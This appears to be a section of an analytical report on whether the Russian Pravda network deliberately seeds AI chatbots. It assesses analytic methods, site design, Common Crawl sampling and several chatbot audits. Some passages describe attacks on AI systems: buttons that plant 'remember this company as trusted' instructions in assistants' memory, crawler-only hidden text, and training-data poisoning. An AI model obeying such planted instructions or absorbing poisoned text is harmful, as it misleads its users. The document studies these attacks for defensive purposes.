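A deceiver who knows how analysts work will fake the evidence that best distinguishes between rival explanations. Pope and colleagues distinguish simulation (showing something false) from dissimulation (hiding something true). A contractor might circulate an impressive AI plan without disclosing that it has assigned nobody to carry it out.

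In the invented example, the plan had a likelihood of 0.4 under the performative explanation. If the contractor wanted publicity and was itself likely to leak the plan, 0.8 might be more realistic. That change would raise the final probability of the performative explanation from 0.25 to 0.40 and lower that of a real attempt from 0.72 to 0.58. If instead an outside rival might have forged the plan to discredit an operator with no interest in AI, the likelihood under the incidental explanation might be 0.2 rather than 0.02, which would raise that explanation's final probability to 0.18.

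Heuer suggests that analysts rate how easily someone could fake each item and who would have an incentive to do so. Pope and colleagues think ACH's advice to delete weak evidence is a deeper problem. A deceiver can plant a few strong items but will struggle to make dozens of minor details agree with them, so an analyst who deletes those details loses the best chance of noticing the deception. Weak items can also add up. Eight independent items, each as weak as "few human readers" in the example, would together favour the real explanation over the incidental one by about ten to one.

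Frank Stech and Christopher Elsaesser developed ACH-CD (for "counter-deception"), a version of ACH that requires analysts to consider how often the evidence would appear even if the suspected explanation were false. Their *Midway Revisited* (2004) describes a process that starts with a list of hypotheses, builds a belief network from them, and calculates which observations would best distinguish them. A deceiver must hide these observations, so analysts look for them. *Midway Revisited* illustrates the process, with the benefit of hindsight, using the Battle of Midway in 1942, where the Japanese navy might have detected the deception that allowed American carriers to ambush its fleet.

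Pope and colleagues' version, ACH-SL, uses subjective logic, a probability calculus that lets an analyst record ignorance separately from likelihood. Evidence that nobody has been able to observe stays in the model, marked as completely uncertain. An analyst using ordinary ACH might leave it out, even though a deceiver may be the reason it is missing. The software calculates how diagnostic each item is from the probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to guess. It also measures how much the items conflict over each explanation. Serious conflict can be a sign of deception, or just that the analyst misread something.

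A rule from Barton Whaley, a historian of deception, gives some reason to hope that such checks can work. He held that every deception creates at least two incongruities, one about what the deceiver hides and one about what the deceiver shows. A contractor staging an AI campaign would have to show activity and hide the lack of follow-up, so its public claims might not match its staffing or software. *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception* cites Whaley's rule but argues that counter-deception methods from the physical world don't hold up in cyberspace.

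### What happened when researchers tested ACH

In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, the US Congress made structured analytic techniques mandatory in intelligence work. American and British manuals recommend one of these techniques, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The American manual describes ACH as highly effective but, as Mandel and colleagues note, cites no evidence for this.

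*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports one of the first proper tests of ACH. It examined whether the technique reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. (The team republished the experiment in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author.) Twenty-four employees of a research company considered what had caused the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. They received 60 items of evidence in four rounds and had three explanations to choose from: a crewman had rammed the gunpowder too hard, friction had ignited it, or a gun captain had planted a device. Half learned ACH and filled in a matrix as they read, while the other half rated the evidence at the end.

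People in both groups gave more weight to evidence that supported the explanation they currently favoured. Among those who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation between their confidence in an explanation and their later ratings of evidence for it was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among the experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ACH may have helped the novices, but each subgroup had only five to seven people.

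Mandel and colleagues ran a more rigorous test with 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned 25 to receive ACH training and use the technique, while the other 25 could work however they liked. All the analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They were told the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in it. The researchers could therefore calculate a correct answer with Bayes' rule, assuming the characteristics were independent. The most likely tribe had a probability of 46%.

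On average, the probabilities from the ACH group were wrong by 0.26 and those from the control group by 0.21. Random guesses would have been wrong by 0.33. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the plausible range ran from a very slight benefit of ACH (0.02) to considerable harm (0.11). Both groups also gave probabilities that added up to far more than 1, with an average total of 1.77 with ACH and 1.54 without.

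ACH did make analysts much better at judging which characteristics were useful for identifying the tribe. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the control group. Analysts need this skill to recognize that low readership is weak evidence about an operator's motive. But the ACH users who were better at judging usefulness were hardly any more accurate in their final probabilities.

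Two simple statistical corrections improved accuracy more than the training did. The first was recalibration, which here means changing each analyst's probabilities as little as possible so that they add up to 1. An analyst who answered 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 would end up with 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. This reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15, a 35% reduction. The second was averaging the recalibrated answers of all 50 analysts, which lowered the error to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%.

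The 61% reduction in error is less impressive than it sounds, because averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. Averages are less extreme than individual guesses, and that alone brings them closer to the truth in a task like this. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random answers, so the analysts had some real knowledge to pool. Groups of two or three were enough to get most of the reduction in error.

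For judgements of intent, recalibrating probabilities to add up to 1 is safe only if the explanations exclude each other. An analyst who gives 0.7 to "the operator wanted to change AI outputs" and 0.6 to "the operator wanted to be seen trying" hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because both could be true. Shrinking those numbers would distort a sensible opinion.

Dhami and colleagues examined what the same 50 analysts wrote while they worked. Only 5 of the 25 in the ACH group followed the instruction to rely solely on inconsistent evidence. Most used both consistent and inconsistent evidence, as one should under Bayes' rule. Only 3 of the ACH group used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the control group, which is a serious omission because the sizes were the priors. The right tribe was picked by 9 of the 25 ACH users and 8 of the 24 control analysts who gave an answer.

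These analysts had exact figures, which analysts rarely have in real work. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence about suspects in six graffiti cases, such as a background check that made gang membership "likely" or a claim from a "fairly reliable" informant. Participants first said what probability each phrase meant to them, so the researchers could check whether each person's conclusions followed from that person's own reading of the evidence. ACH users did no better than the control group. Both groups changed their minds too little in response to the evidence and gave inconsistent answers to cases with the same structure. The ACH users also gave weight to evidence that favoured neither side.

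Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 test by Martha Whitesmith, in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. The test used the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British analysts, with a scenario adapted from intelligence on Iraq. It is especially relevant to influence operations because the possibility that someone was lying had the greatest influence on how credible participants found the information, but that version of ACH didn't use credibility ratings in its scores. An analyst could therefore decide that a contractor's leaked plan was probably a boast and still enter it in the matrix without reducing its weight.

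The layout of the matrix may also affect which evidence people use. When 161 staff and students at a British university compared two explanations, those who saw the explanations in rows were more likely to use inconsistent evidence as well as consistent evidence than to rely on consistent evidence alone. The usual ACH layout, with explanations in columns, did not have this advantage. Not all analysts have the bias that Heuer wanted to correct. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets without ACH training, about two-thirds weighed evidence for and against each explanation. Nearly all of these adjusted their choice when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as ACH prescribes, did the same, though that group had just nine people.

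### The audit trail and what remains untested

Heuer also argues for ACH because its matrix leaves an audit trail, a benefit that doesn't depend on the technique improving accuracy. He considers the trail particularly useful on controversial questions. If DFRLab had published a matrix with its judgement of the Pravda network's intent, a critic could dispute a particular row.

Dhami and colleagues' results weaken this argument too. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix. In the control group, all 16 analysts whose reasoning the researchers could follow reached a conclusion that matched that reasoning. Only one ACH user applied the rating scale consistently. An audit trail can therefore be a poor record of how the analyst reached the answer, though it may still help outsiders check whether the ratings are reasonable.

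Critics disagree about what should replace ACH. Dhami and colleagues suggest Bayesian reasoning, and there is some evidence that people can learn it quickly. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which analysts first gave probabilities for two alternatives and then chose between them. Only 53% consistently chose the one they had rated as more probable, but after brief Bayesian training 83% did. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal, prefers a matrix that scores how well each hypothesis explains the evidence as a whole. He is right that a single inconsistent item shouldn't sink a hypothesis. But a method that rewards a good explanation might also reward a good story, and "Moscow is poisoning the chatbots" is a better story than "a web developer in Simferopol automated everything". (His claim that only one proper empirical study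 of ACH exists is wrong, as researchers had published at least six experiments by then.)

Defenders of ACH can object that these tasks were artificial. Dhami and colleagues reply that a technique that fails on tidy problems is unlikely to succeed on messy ones. This is reasonable for weighing evidence, but participants received a complete list of explanations, so the experiments couldn't show whether step 1 helps people think of one they would have missed. That may be the part of ACH that matters most for judging intent. Someone who has only considered whether a campaign against chatbots is working might benefit a great deal from having to list "performative" as a possible explanation.

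There is also little evidence on whether ACH helps teams, as Heuer believed, or helps in investigations that last months. The deception-aware versions need tests in which one group plants evidence and another tries to find it. Judgements about motive are even harder to test. Researchers can calculate which tribe a fictional prisoner probably belongs to, but they can score a judgement about a contractor's intent only if the contractor's private records come out.

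## Evidence from the design of websites and the crawlers that visit them

Investigators rarely obtain a contractor's private records, but anyone can examine its websites. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project did this with the Pravda sites and argued that their likeliest audience is automated. DFRLab followed in April 2026 with an audit of what crawlers had collected from them. (A crawler is a program that fetches web pages in bulk for a search engine, an archive or an AI developer.)

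### The argument from neglected readers

The American Sunlight Project counted 97 distinct sites across 182 domains and subdomains, and found them unpleasant to use. They had no search function, pictures and videos overlapped, and the home pages often failed to load more articles when a reader scrolled down. RT's own website, by comparison, has clear menus and a working search box. The Taiwan edition also spelled the BRICS group of countries "BRIKS", a spelling carried over from Russian.

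Few people seemed to read the sites. The US edition had only 955 visits in December 2024, and they lasted 29 seconds on average. The home pages linked to 67 Telegram channels with a median of 8 subscribers, and only 8 of them had more than 30. The 12 X accounts that still worked had a median of 20 followers and all followed each other.

The operators also copied the same material from site to site. The editions for North Korea and Syria had identical English home pages, and a new English option on most foreign-language editions would create more duplicates. The group added that the sites used search-engine optimisation, that the network began a few months after ChatGPT's release, and that it had spread content from CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that uses language models to write articles. It reasoned that an operator who wanted human readers would have built better sites and promoted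 them. RT, for example, had put considerable resources into reaching Americans through the company Tenet Media. The group therefore thought that the network "may have been custom-built" to flood language models.

It gave two other explanations, which it thinks could be true alongside LLM grooming and even reinforce it. One is saturating the web so that people come across the material directly or through sites that quote it. The other is exposing people repeatedly to the same claim in apparently separate places, such as a news site, a Telegram channel and an encyclopedia.

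The American Sunlight Project's use of "automated" is ambiguous because it covers both search engines' crawlers and the programs that collect text for language models. A site owner who tries to attract Google's crawler is trying to reach the people who search with Google. The network's most likely audience could therefore be "automated" even if nobody in Simferopol had ever thought about chatbots. The CopyCop connection isn't evidence of an intent to reach AI systems either, since people can use AI to write articles without wanting AI to read them.

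### How ten sites became 3.6 million articles

The group's best-known number is an extrapolation. It picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours. The total was 2,134 articles, or 213.4 per site. Multiplying this by the number of sites gave 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or "more than 3.6 million" a year. (There is a small slip here, because 20,273 is the figure for 95 sites. For 97 it would be about 20,700.)

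The choice of sites affected the estimate more than the slip did. The Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the articles, over half the total. Without it, the same calculation gives about 2.0 million articles a year. Replacing it with the US edition, which had 3,474 articles in 48 hours, gives about 8.0 million. The group knew that it had missed some of the busiest sites and said the estimate was probably too low. It was right, since CheckFirst's count for 2025 is almost twice as high.

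The counts for individual sites are better evidence of purpose than the total. The editions for Cameroon and Guinea-Bissau published five and three articles in two days, and half of the sampled sites published fewer than 30. Some of these sites were only weeks old and may have become busier later, but at that rate they contributed almost nothing to any effort to flood training data. They did increase the number of countries covered, which could matter to a contractor paid by that number. They could also exist because automation made them inexpensive to add.

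### Other explanations for the neglect

A missing search box makes a site worse for people without making it better for a crawler. A crawler needs text in the page's source code, working links and, ideally, a list of pages. The usability problems therefore show that the operators put little effort into serving their readers. A small web developer who automates everything or a contractor paid by the article would do the same. TigerWeb's founder was working this way long before chatbots were widely used. According to VIGINUM, he registered 25 news sites on 2 December 2013, less than three minutes apart.

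The readership figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. DFRLab first saw the US edition on 4 November 2024, so the 955 visits in December were to a site about a month old. A year earlier, the five original editions had between 10,700 (French) and 55,000 (Spanish) visits a month, according to VIGINUM. Those figures are low for a news site, but they show that the US edition was not typical. On X, another 29 of the network's accounts were suspended or disabled, which must have limited its following there.

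Several of the operators' choices make more sense if they wanted people to read the sites. One was to run a Telegram channel, which does nothing to help a crawler collect training data. One of the older sites, dnr-news.ru, reappeared in 2022 with a modern design and in 2024 named two editors on its "About Us" page. From October 2023, VIGINUM also observed 304 automated X accounts promoting the articles by sharing six pages from the French, English and German editions. Those accounts belonged to the Doppelgänger campaign, so TigerWeb or its customer may not have been behind the promotion.

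The timing of new editions suggests an interest in current events. The US edition appeared the day before the presidential election, and the Syrian one shortly after the fall of Bashar al-Assad. On 30 January 2025, a fifth of 100 sampled articles on the US edition were about the previous day's air accident in Washington. Such timing doesn't help to influence a training dataset that a developer will assemble months later. It could help with retrieval, but it would help just as much with reaching people.

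Duplication is harder to interpret. Repeated text may have more influence on a model, or a developer may discard the copies before training. The American Sunlight Project concedes in a footnote that outsiders don't know whether developers would filter out duplicates like these. An operator who knew a lot about training data might have avoided exact copies, while one who knew only that models learn from the web might have made as many as possible. A strategy of saturation or cheap automation would also explain the copies.

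### The launch date

The American Sunlight Project gives conflicting dates for the start of the network. In one passage it gives February 2023, and it treats that timing, three months after ChatGPT's release, as evidence of LLM grooming. In a footnote it gives early 2022. If that date is right, the network is older than ChatGPT and the argument from timing fails.

VIGINUM's records mostly resolve this. Someone registered the German domain on 22 February 2023, which explains the first date and EDMO's statement that the German version came first. But the site published nothing until 23 June, and the other four domains date from 24 June. The network therefore began publishing almost seven months after ChatGPT's release. The date in the footnote is closer to when 41 related sites for Ukrainian towns appeared, in waves between 3 April and 17 December 2022. These sites, mostly with names ending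 in "-news.ru", had the same icon as the Pravda sites and nearly the same design, and were on neighbouring servers.

The launch of the foreign editions after ChatGPT's release is only weak evidence that the operator was targeting chatbots. ChatGPT was public for about 15 of the 24 months after the invasion of Ukraine. If an operator who was simply expanding after the invasion was equally likely to launch the editions in any of those months, the chance of a launch after ChatGPT's release would be about 63%. Even if an operator targeting chatbots was certain to launch after the release, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.6.

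The older design also weakens the argument from usability. DFRLab found that the older sites and the Pravda sites fetch content through the same internal interface, which suggests that TigerWeb reused its existing system. If the crude menus came with that system, TigerWeb chose them before ChatGPT existed.

### What Common Crawl collected

To find out what happened to the pages once they were online, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for material from several operations, then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, could reproduce it. DFRLab gave the model the opening of a known text and checked whether it continued with the original words. It chose a base model, which has not been trained to behave as a chatbot, because that training hides much of what a model has memorised.

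| Material | Found in Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda articles | 37 in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Not testable, as most are newer than the model's data |
| RT article on "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a Doppelgänger site | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
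| Glassbridge news pages | Pages without article text | No |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Almost word for word in one case |

The growth from 37 articles to about 40,000 starts from an unusually low point. In autumn 2024, the operators were moving their sites from separate domains such as pravda-en.com to a single one, news-pravda.com. If DFRLab counted only the new domain, part of the increase comes from that move. The total is also tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly crawl, as DFRLab acknowledges.

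Nor does a site get into Common Crawl in bulk by publishing in bulk. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the archive as a sample that generally contains only part of any website. Sebastian Nagel, one of its engineers, explained the selection on its mailing list in *Mixture of questions* (Hugo and Nagel, 2023). The number of pages the crawler samples from a domain depends on the domain's "harmonic centrality", a measure of how closely links connect it to the rest of the web:

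*H*(*x*) = Σ 1 / *d*(*x*, *y*)

The sum runs over every other domain *y*, and *d* is the number of links on the shortest path between the two domains. A domain one link away adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds ½, and so on. A link from a well-connected site raises the score by bringing thousands of other domains closer, but publishing another million articles on one's own site doesn't change it.

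This gives a rough test of whether an operator understood the archive. Someone who did would try to get links from prominent sites, and could track the results because Common Crawl publishes the scores. The Pravda network is best known for its volume, which is the wrong thing to maximise for this purpose. Moving dozens of sites to one domain may have helped, since it pooled their links. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl began archiving more pages in November 2024 because its crawler had assigned the domain a higher score. But the American Sunlight Project says the move centralised the network and made it easier to automate, which is enough to explain it without assuming that the operator had the archive in mind.

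Being archived isn't enough to influence a model, either. Llama reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, although nearly 10,000 of its pages were archived. DFRLab concludes that archiving doesn't guarantee that a model ingests the text, which is true, but the model may also have seen the pages without memorising them. The RT article was in the archive at least 17 times, and models memorise repeated text more easily. The result gives some reason to doubt DFRLab's prediction that 40,000 Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on issues that matter to Russian foreign policy. DFRLab mentions an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model, but that is evidence about capability. The audit doesn't test DFRLab's confident claim about the network's intent.

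### Glassbridge and the empty pages

Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of four Chinese public relations firms that ran fake news sites carrying pro-Beijing content. Google had blocked more than 1,000 of the sites from its search results since 2022, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Google disrupts global pro-PRC influence campaign*.

These sites have a more modern design than the Pravda sites, and that design kept their articles out of Common Crawl. When someone opens a page, the browser runs a JavaScript program that fetches the article and inserts it. Common Crawl's crawler downloads the page's source code without running the program, so it saves the page without the article. DFRLab checked several archived pages and found no article text in any of them.

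An operator seriously trying to get its pages into training data would probably have checked what Common Crawl had saved and changed the template. So the empty pages are fairly good evidence that the Glassbridge firms weren't targeting Common Crawl, or at least weren't checking their work. They are weaker evidence about whether the firms were targeting retrieval, because some search engines' crawlers do run JavaScript.

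Paid press releases on the same sites did reach the model, because they loaded without JavaScript. In March 2023 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN issued a release about its documentary on the Iraq War, and Llama could continue it almost word for word. Llama could also reproduce the telephone numbers of companies that had paid for announcements, presumably to attract customers. The Glassbridge material that a model demonstrably absorbed was therefore ordinary publicity, and the most natural explanation is that it reached the model incidentally.

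### Pravda links on Wikipedia

Wikipedia would be an obvious target for someone trying to influence AI, because it is a standard source of training data and a link from it can lead crawlers to give a site higher priority. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) breaks down the 1,907 links to the network that CheckFirst found on 1,672 Wikipedia pages.

Most of the Wikipedia links don't look like an attempt to reach Western chatbots. The Russian Wikipedia had 922 and the Ukrainian one 580, together 79% of the total, while the English Wikipedia had 133, the French 28 and the German 19. The most frequent destination was crimea-news.com, a local news site from 2013. Many links supported biographies, regional politics or chronologies of the war. Since the invasion, the Ukrainian pages had concentrated on Russian attacks and military losses, which the Kremlin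 is unlikely to want to promote. An editor looking for a source on a minor event in Crimea could easily have found one of these sites through a search engine.

DFRLab interprets the pattern as a sign that the sources "were strategically utilized" to shape the historical record. The link counts can't establish that, because they don't show who added the links. Some cases do look odd. In December 2023, VIGINUM noticed that a user had inserted two articles from the French Pravda site into a page about a naval operation in the Red Sea, one day after the page was created. Wikipedia's edit histories are public, so researchers could check whether a few accounts that did little else had added most of the links. That would be evidence of a deliberate campaign on Wikipedia, though the campaign might still be aimed at Wikipedia's many human readers rather than AI systems.

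### Crawler settings that come as standard

DFRLab partly attributes the Pravda network's presence in Common Crawl to two files on its sites. One is robots.txt, in which a site's owner states which pages crawlers may visit. Crawlers can ignore it, but the major ones generally comply. The other is the sitemap, a list of the site's pages that saves crawlers from finding them by following links. The Pravda sites allow crawlers and provide a sitemap, but a great many websites do both without any plan for AI, which makes it difficult to infer intent from these files.

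*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) examined the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a valid file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The Pravda sites' openness to AI crawlers looks normal for misinformation sites, about 91% of which bar no AI crawler completely, though it looks suspicious next to a reputable newspaper. Even if every operator targeting AI left its sites open, the likelihood ratio in favour of targeting would be 1/0.91, or about 1.1.

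The contrast with newspapers is also recent, and it comes from changes the newspapers made. The share of reputable sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the misinformation sites hardly changed their robots.txt files. As more publishers block crawlers, unreliable sites may make up a larger share of what crawlers can collect, even if the owners of those sites do nothing.

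Sitemaps are just as ordinary. Since version 5.5, released in 2020, the publishing software WordPress has automatically generated a sitemap and listed it in robots.txt so that search engines can find it (WordPress, 2020). Common Crawl's crawler uses any sitemap listed there, so the owner of a new blog may be helping Common Crawl without having heard of it. Whether or not the Pravda sites run on WordPress, TigerWeb sells search-engine optimisation, and a sitemap is a basic part of that service.

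A robots.txt file that named AI crawlers and gave them access that other crawlers lacked would be stronger evidence of intent to target AI systems. DFRLab reports no such rule on the Pravda sites.

### Text that only a machine would read

Better evidence would be content that serves no purpose for human readers, such as text visible to AI systems but not to people. Businesses already use something close to this. Microsoft (2026) describes websites with a button that offers to summarise the page with AI and, when clicked, opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. If the assistant stores this in its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations.

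In 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different requests of this sort from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance and health. All were real businesses, and one sold security products.

No visitor needs a sentence telling an assistant what to remember, so whoever wrote it almost certainly wanted to change what the assistant says. That inference holds even if the method fails. Microsoft found that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some of the behaviour no longer occurred in its own Copilot. We can be less certain whose intention it was. Free tools let website owners add such a button with a plugin, and some owners may never have read the request inside it. A marketing agency might also install one mainly to show a client that it was doing something about AI, which would be a small commercial example of the performative explanation.

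A propaganda site could show similar signs, such as instructions to an AI system hidden in a page, or a special version of the page written for AI crawlers. Crawlers usually identify themselves by name, so a server can send them different text from what a person would see. Investigators can test for this by requesting the same page twice, once as an ordinary browser and once under an AI crawler's name, and comparing the results. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under AI crawlers' names to find sites that block them, and the same method could find sites that send them different text. The method would miss a server that also checks whether the request comes from the AI company's own network.

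Finding machine-only text would change an assessment far more than failing to find it. Suppose that one in five operators who target AI use such text, compared with one in a thousand of those who don't target AI. Finding it would then multiply the odds that an operator was targeting AI, rather than affecting it incidentally, by 200. A thorough search that found nothing would multiply those odds by about 0.8, because operators can get their content into training data with ordinary articles. The American Sunlight Project and DFRLab report no hidden text or crawler-only pages on the Pravda sites, but they don't describe looking for them.

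## Evidence from audits of chatbot answers

Much of the public case that the Pravda network is aimed at AI systems rests on chatbots' answers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about false stories that the network had spread, and they repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) treats this as confirmation that the network is "deliberately infiltrating" the data that chatbots retrieve. In October 2025, Alyukov and colleagues reported a rate of only 5% from a similar test and attributed the repetition to data voids, which are topics with few reliable sources.

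Later audits have mostly been larger, but their results range from under 10% to about 70%. Most of that variation comes from the auditors' choices of questions, languages and scoring. Even an accurate figure would measure only the effect on chatbots, not the operator's intent.

### The main audits

*GEO for Geopolitics*, a July 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, tested claims from a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Euronews reported that Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021 and that the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. One of the foundation's claims is that Ukraine uses the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products.

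The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that rates websites for disinformation risk, asked only about data voids in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). These are topics that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream media hardly mention.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined which sources AI assistants cited in answers about Latvia's October 2026 parliamentary election. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga published the paper.

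In the largest audit, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Princeton researchers Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to write questions, put them to five models and score the answers. The software drew some questions from Kremlin propaganda and others from ordinary news reports about Ukraine.

| Audit | Questions | Models and languages | Answers | Headline figure |
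|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims from Pravda sites, each put in three ways | 10 chatbots | 450 | 33% repeated the claim, with or without a caveat |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, ten of them on very specific claims | 4 chatbots; English | 416 | 5% supported a false claim, 8% cited a Pravda site |
| Miller and colleagues | 50 claims from ten articles by one sanctioned group | 5 models; English, French, German | About 3,000 | 16.6% served the group's aims |
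| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 models | 128 per model | 70% and 71% repeated the claim, even if only to dispute it |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The Latvian election | 4 assistants; Latvian, Russian, English | 18,263 | 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited a hostile-state source |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news about Ukraine | 5 models | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched a propaganda narrative |

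### Why the headline figures differ

How an audit scores answers strongly affects the rate it reports. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot also urged caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the false claim. GDI's figure is higher still because it includes answers that repeat a claim and then contradict it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. These are about 20% and 34% of all their answers, far below GDI's headline figure of 70%.

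Auditors can also report different rates from the same data, depending on which answers they count. Alyukov and colleagues found Pravda links in 34 of 416 answers (8%), but only four of those answers (1% of the total) used the links to support a false claim. In the Demos audit, a further 30.9% of answers discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Counting them would raise the figure from 16.6% to 47.5%.

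Chatbots in the two 2025 audits linked to Pravda sites at broadly similar rates, although the audits' headline results are much further apart. NewsGuard found such links in 56 of its 450 answers (12%), and Alyukov and colleagues found them in 8% of theirs. However, nearly all of the links that Alyukov and colleagues found came from Microsoft's Copilot, while seven of NewsGuard's ten chatbots cited the network.

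The wording of questions also affects audit results. A third of NewsGuard's questions asked about a claim neutrally, a third assumed it was true, and a third tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Six of the ten chatbots answered "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" as if the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network, which he had not. In an October 2025 audit of 300 queries in five languages, ISD found sources attributed to the Kremlin in almost a quarter of responses to malicious queries and just over 10% of responses to neutral ones. Malicious questions are useful for testing a chatbot's safeguards but give a poor estimate of what ordinary users see.

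The choice of topic probably matters even more. GDI looked for questions that only pro-Kremlin sites had covered, so its 70% figure applies to questions that fall in a data void. Greene and Shapiro studied chatbot answers more generally, so the two results can both be right even though theirs is much lower. In their own account of the work, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), they report that answers matched propaganda narratives less than 10% of the time even on questions drawn from propaganda, and less often on normal questions about Ukraine.

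NewsGuard's 2025 audit also didn't measure how often chatbots repeated false claims that the Pravda network hadn't spread, so its 33% rate for claims the network did spread is hard to interpret. NewsGuard's January 2026 monitor allows a rough comparison, since it covers false claims on controversial news topics in general. The 11 AI tools it tested repeated them more than 28% of the time. The models had changed by then, and some of the later claims were probably Russian as well. Still, much of the 33% may reflect how chatbots handle any falsehood in a leading question.

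Auditors who count sources have to decide which sources are hostile. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, reports that AI platforms cite propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. But it counts propaganda "aligned with the interests of U.S. adversaries", a much broader category than covert Russian websites.

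Language made a bigger difference than almost anything else in the Latvian study. Sources that a hostile state owned or influenced appeared in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. Kamińska and Klynina (2026) also found that language matters in *Friend or Foe?*, which put ten contested narratives about the war to four open models in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The models shared a base, but developers had adapted them for different linguistic communities. Training text, language coverage and prompt format affected the answers more than the culture each model nominally came from. An English-only audit such as Alyukov and colleagues' can't show what chatbots would tell a Russian speaker in Riga.

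The version of the model tested also matters. OpenAI told Euronews that Demos had tested a model available only to developers, not the public ChatGPT, and that the company had since retired it. Mistral also said the study used its raw model rather than its finished product. Alyukov and colleagues used the public web interfaces, which are closer to what people see. A chatbot also may not link to every source it uses. GDI noticed that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so its researchers had to read the answers to identify the sources.

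Finally, the number of answers can make an audit look more precise than it is. NewsGuard's 450 answers concern only 15 claims, and asking more chatbots about the same 15 wouldn't show how they handle a sixteenth. If the repetition rate varies between claims with a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the average across *n* claims is about

*s* / √*n*

If *s* is 30 percentage points, the margin of error is about 15 points either way with 15 claims and less than one point with 6,000 questions. The formula assumes that the auditor picked the claims at random. If the auditor picked the most troublesome ones, asking about more of them doesn't remove the bias.

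Chatbots are also inconsistent. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. The answers ranged from a statement that there was no evidence of this to a flat claim that Russia had taken the town.

### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues tried to use the pattern of citations to decide between LLM grooming and data voids as explanations. They reasoned that successful grooming would produce references to Pravda sites "broadly across prompt types". Of their 13 prompts, three concerned well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked, five came from NewsGuard, and five copied very specific claims from Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The copied claims produced 20 references to Pravda sites, the NewsGuard prompts produced 14, and the well-known falsehoods produced none.

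Three prompts are a very small sample, no matter how many times the researchers repeated them. Even if a third of all prompts on well-known falsehoods led to Pravda citations, three prompts picked at random would have a 30% chance of producing none.

A more serious problem is that the prediction fits an operation aimed at training data better than one aimed at retrieval. A model that had learned pro-Kremlin text in training might repeat it in response to many kinds of question, but it would do so without a genuine link to the page, because the links in these answers come from web search. Counting links therefore can't test for grooming through training data.

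An operator working through search would expect to succeed mainly on obscure topics, where there is little competition, as VIGINUM saw on Google in 2023. A contractor making a show of targeting AI, or a web developer who had never thought about AI, would get the same result. The finding is about equally likely under all three explanations, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

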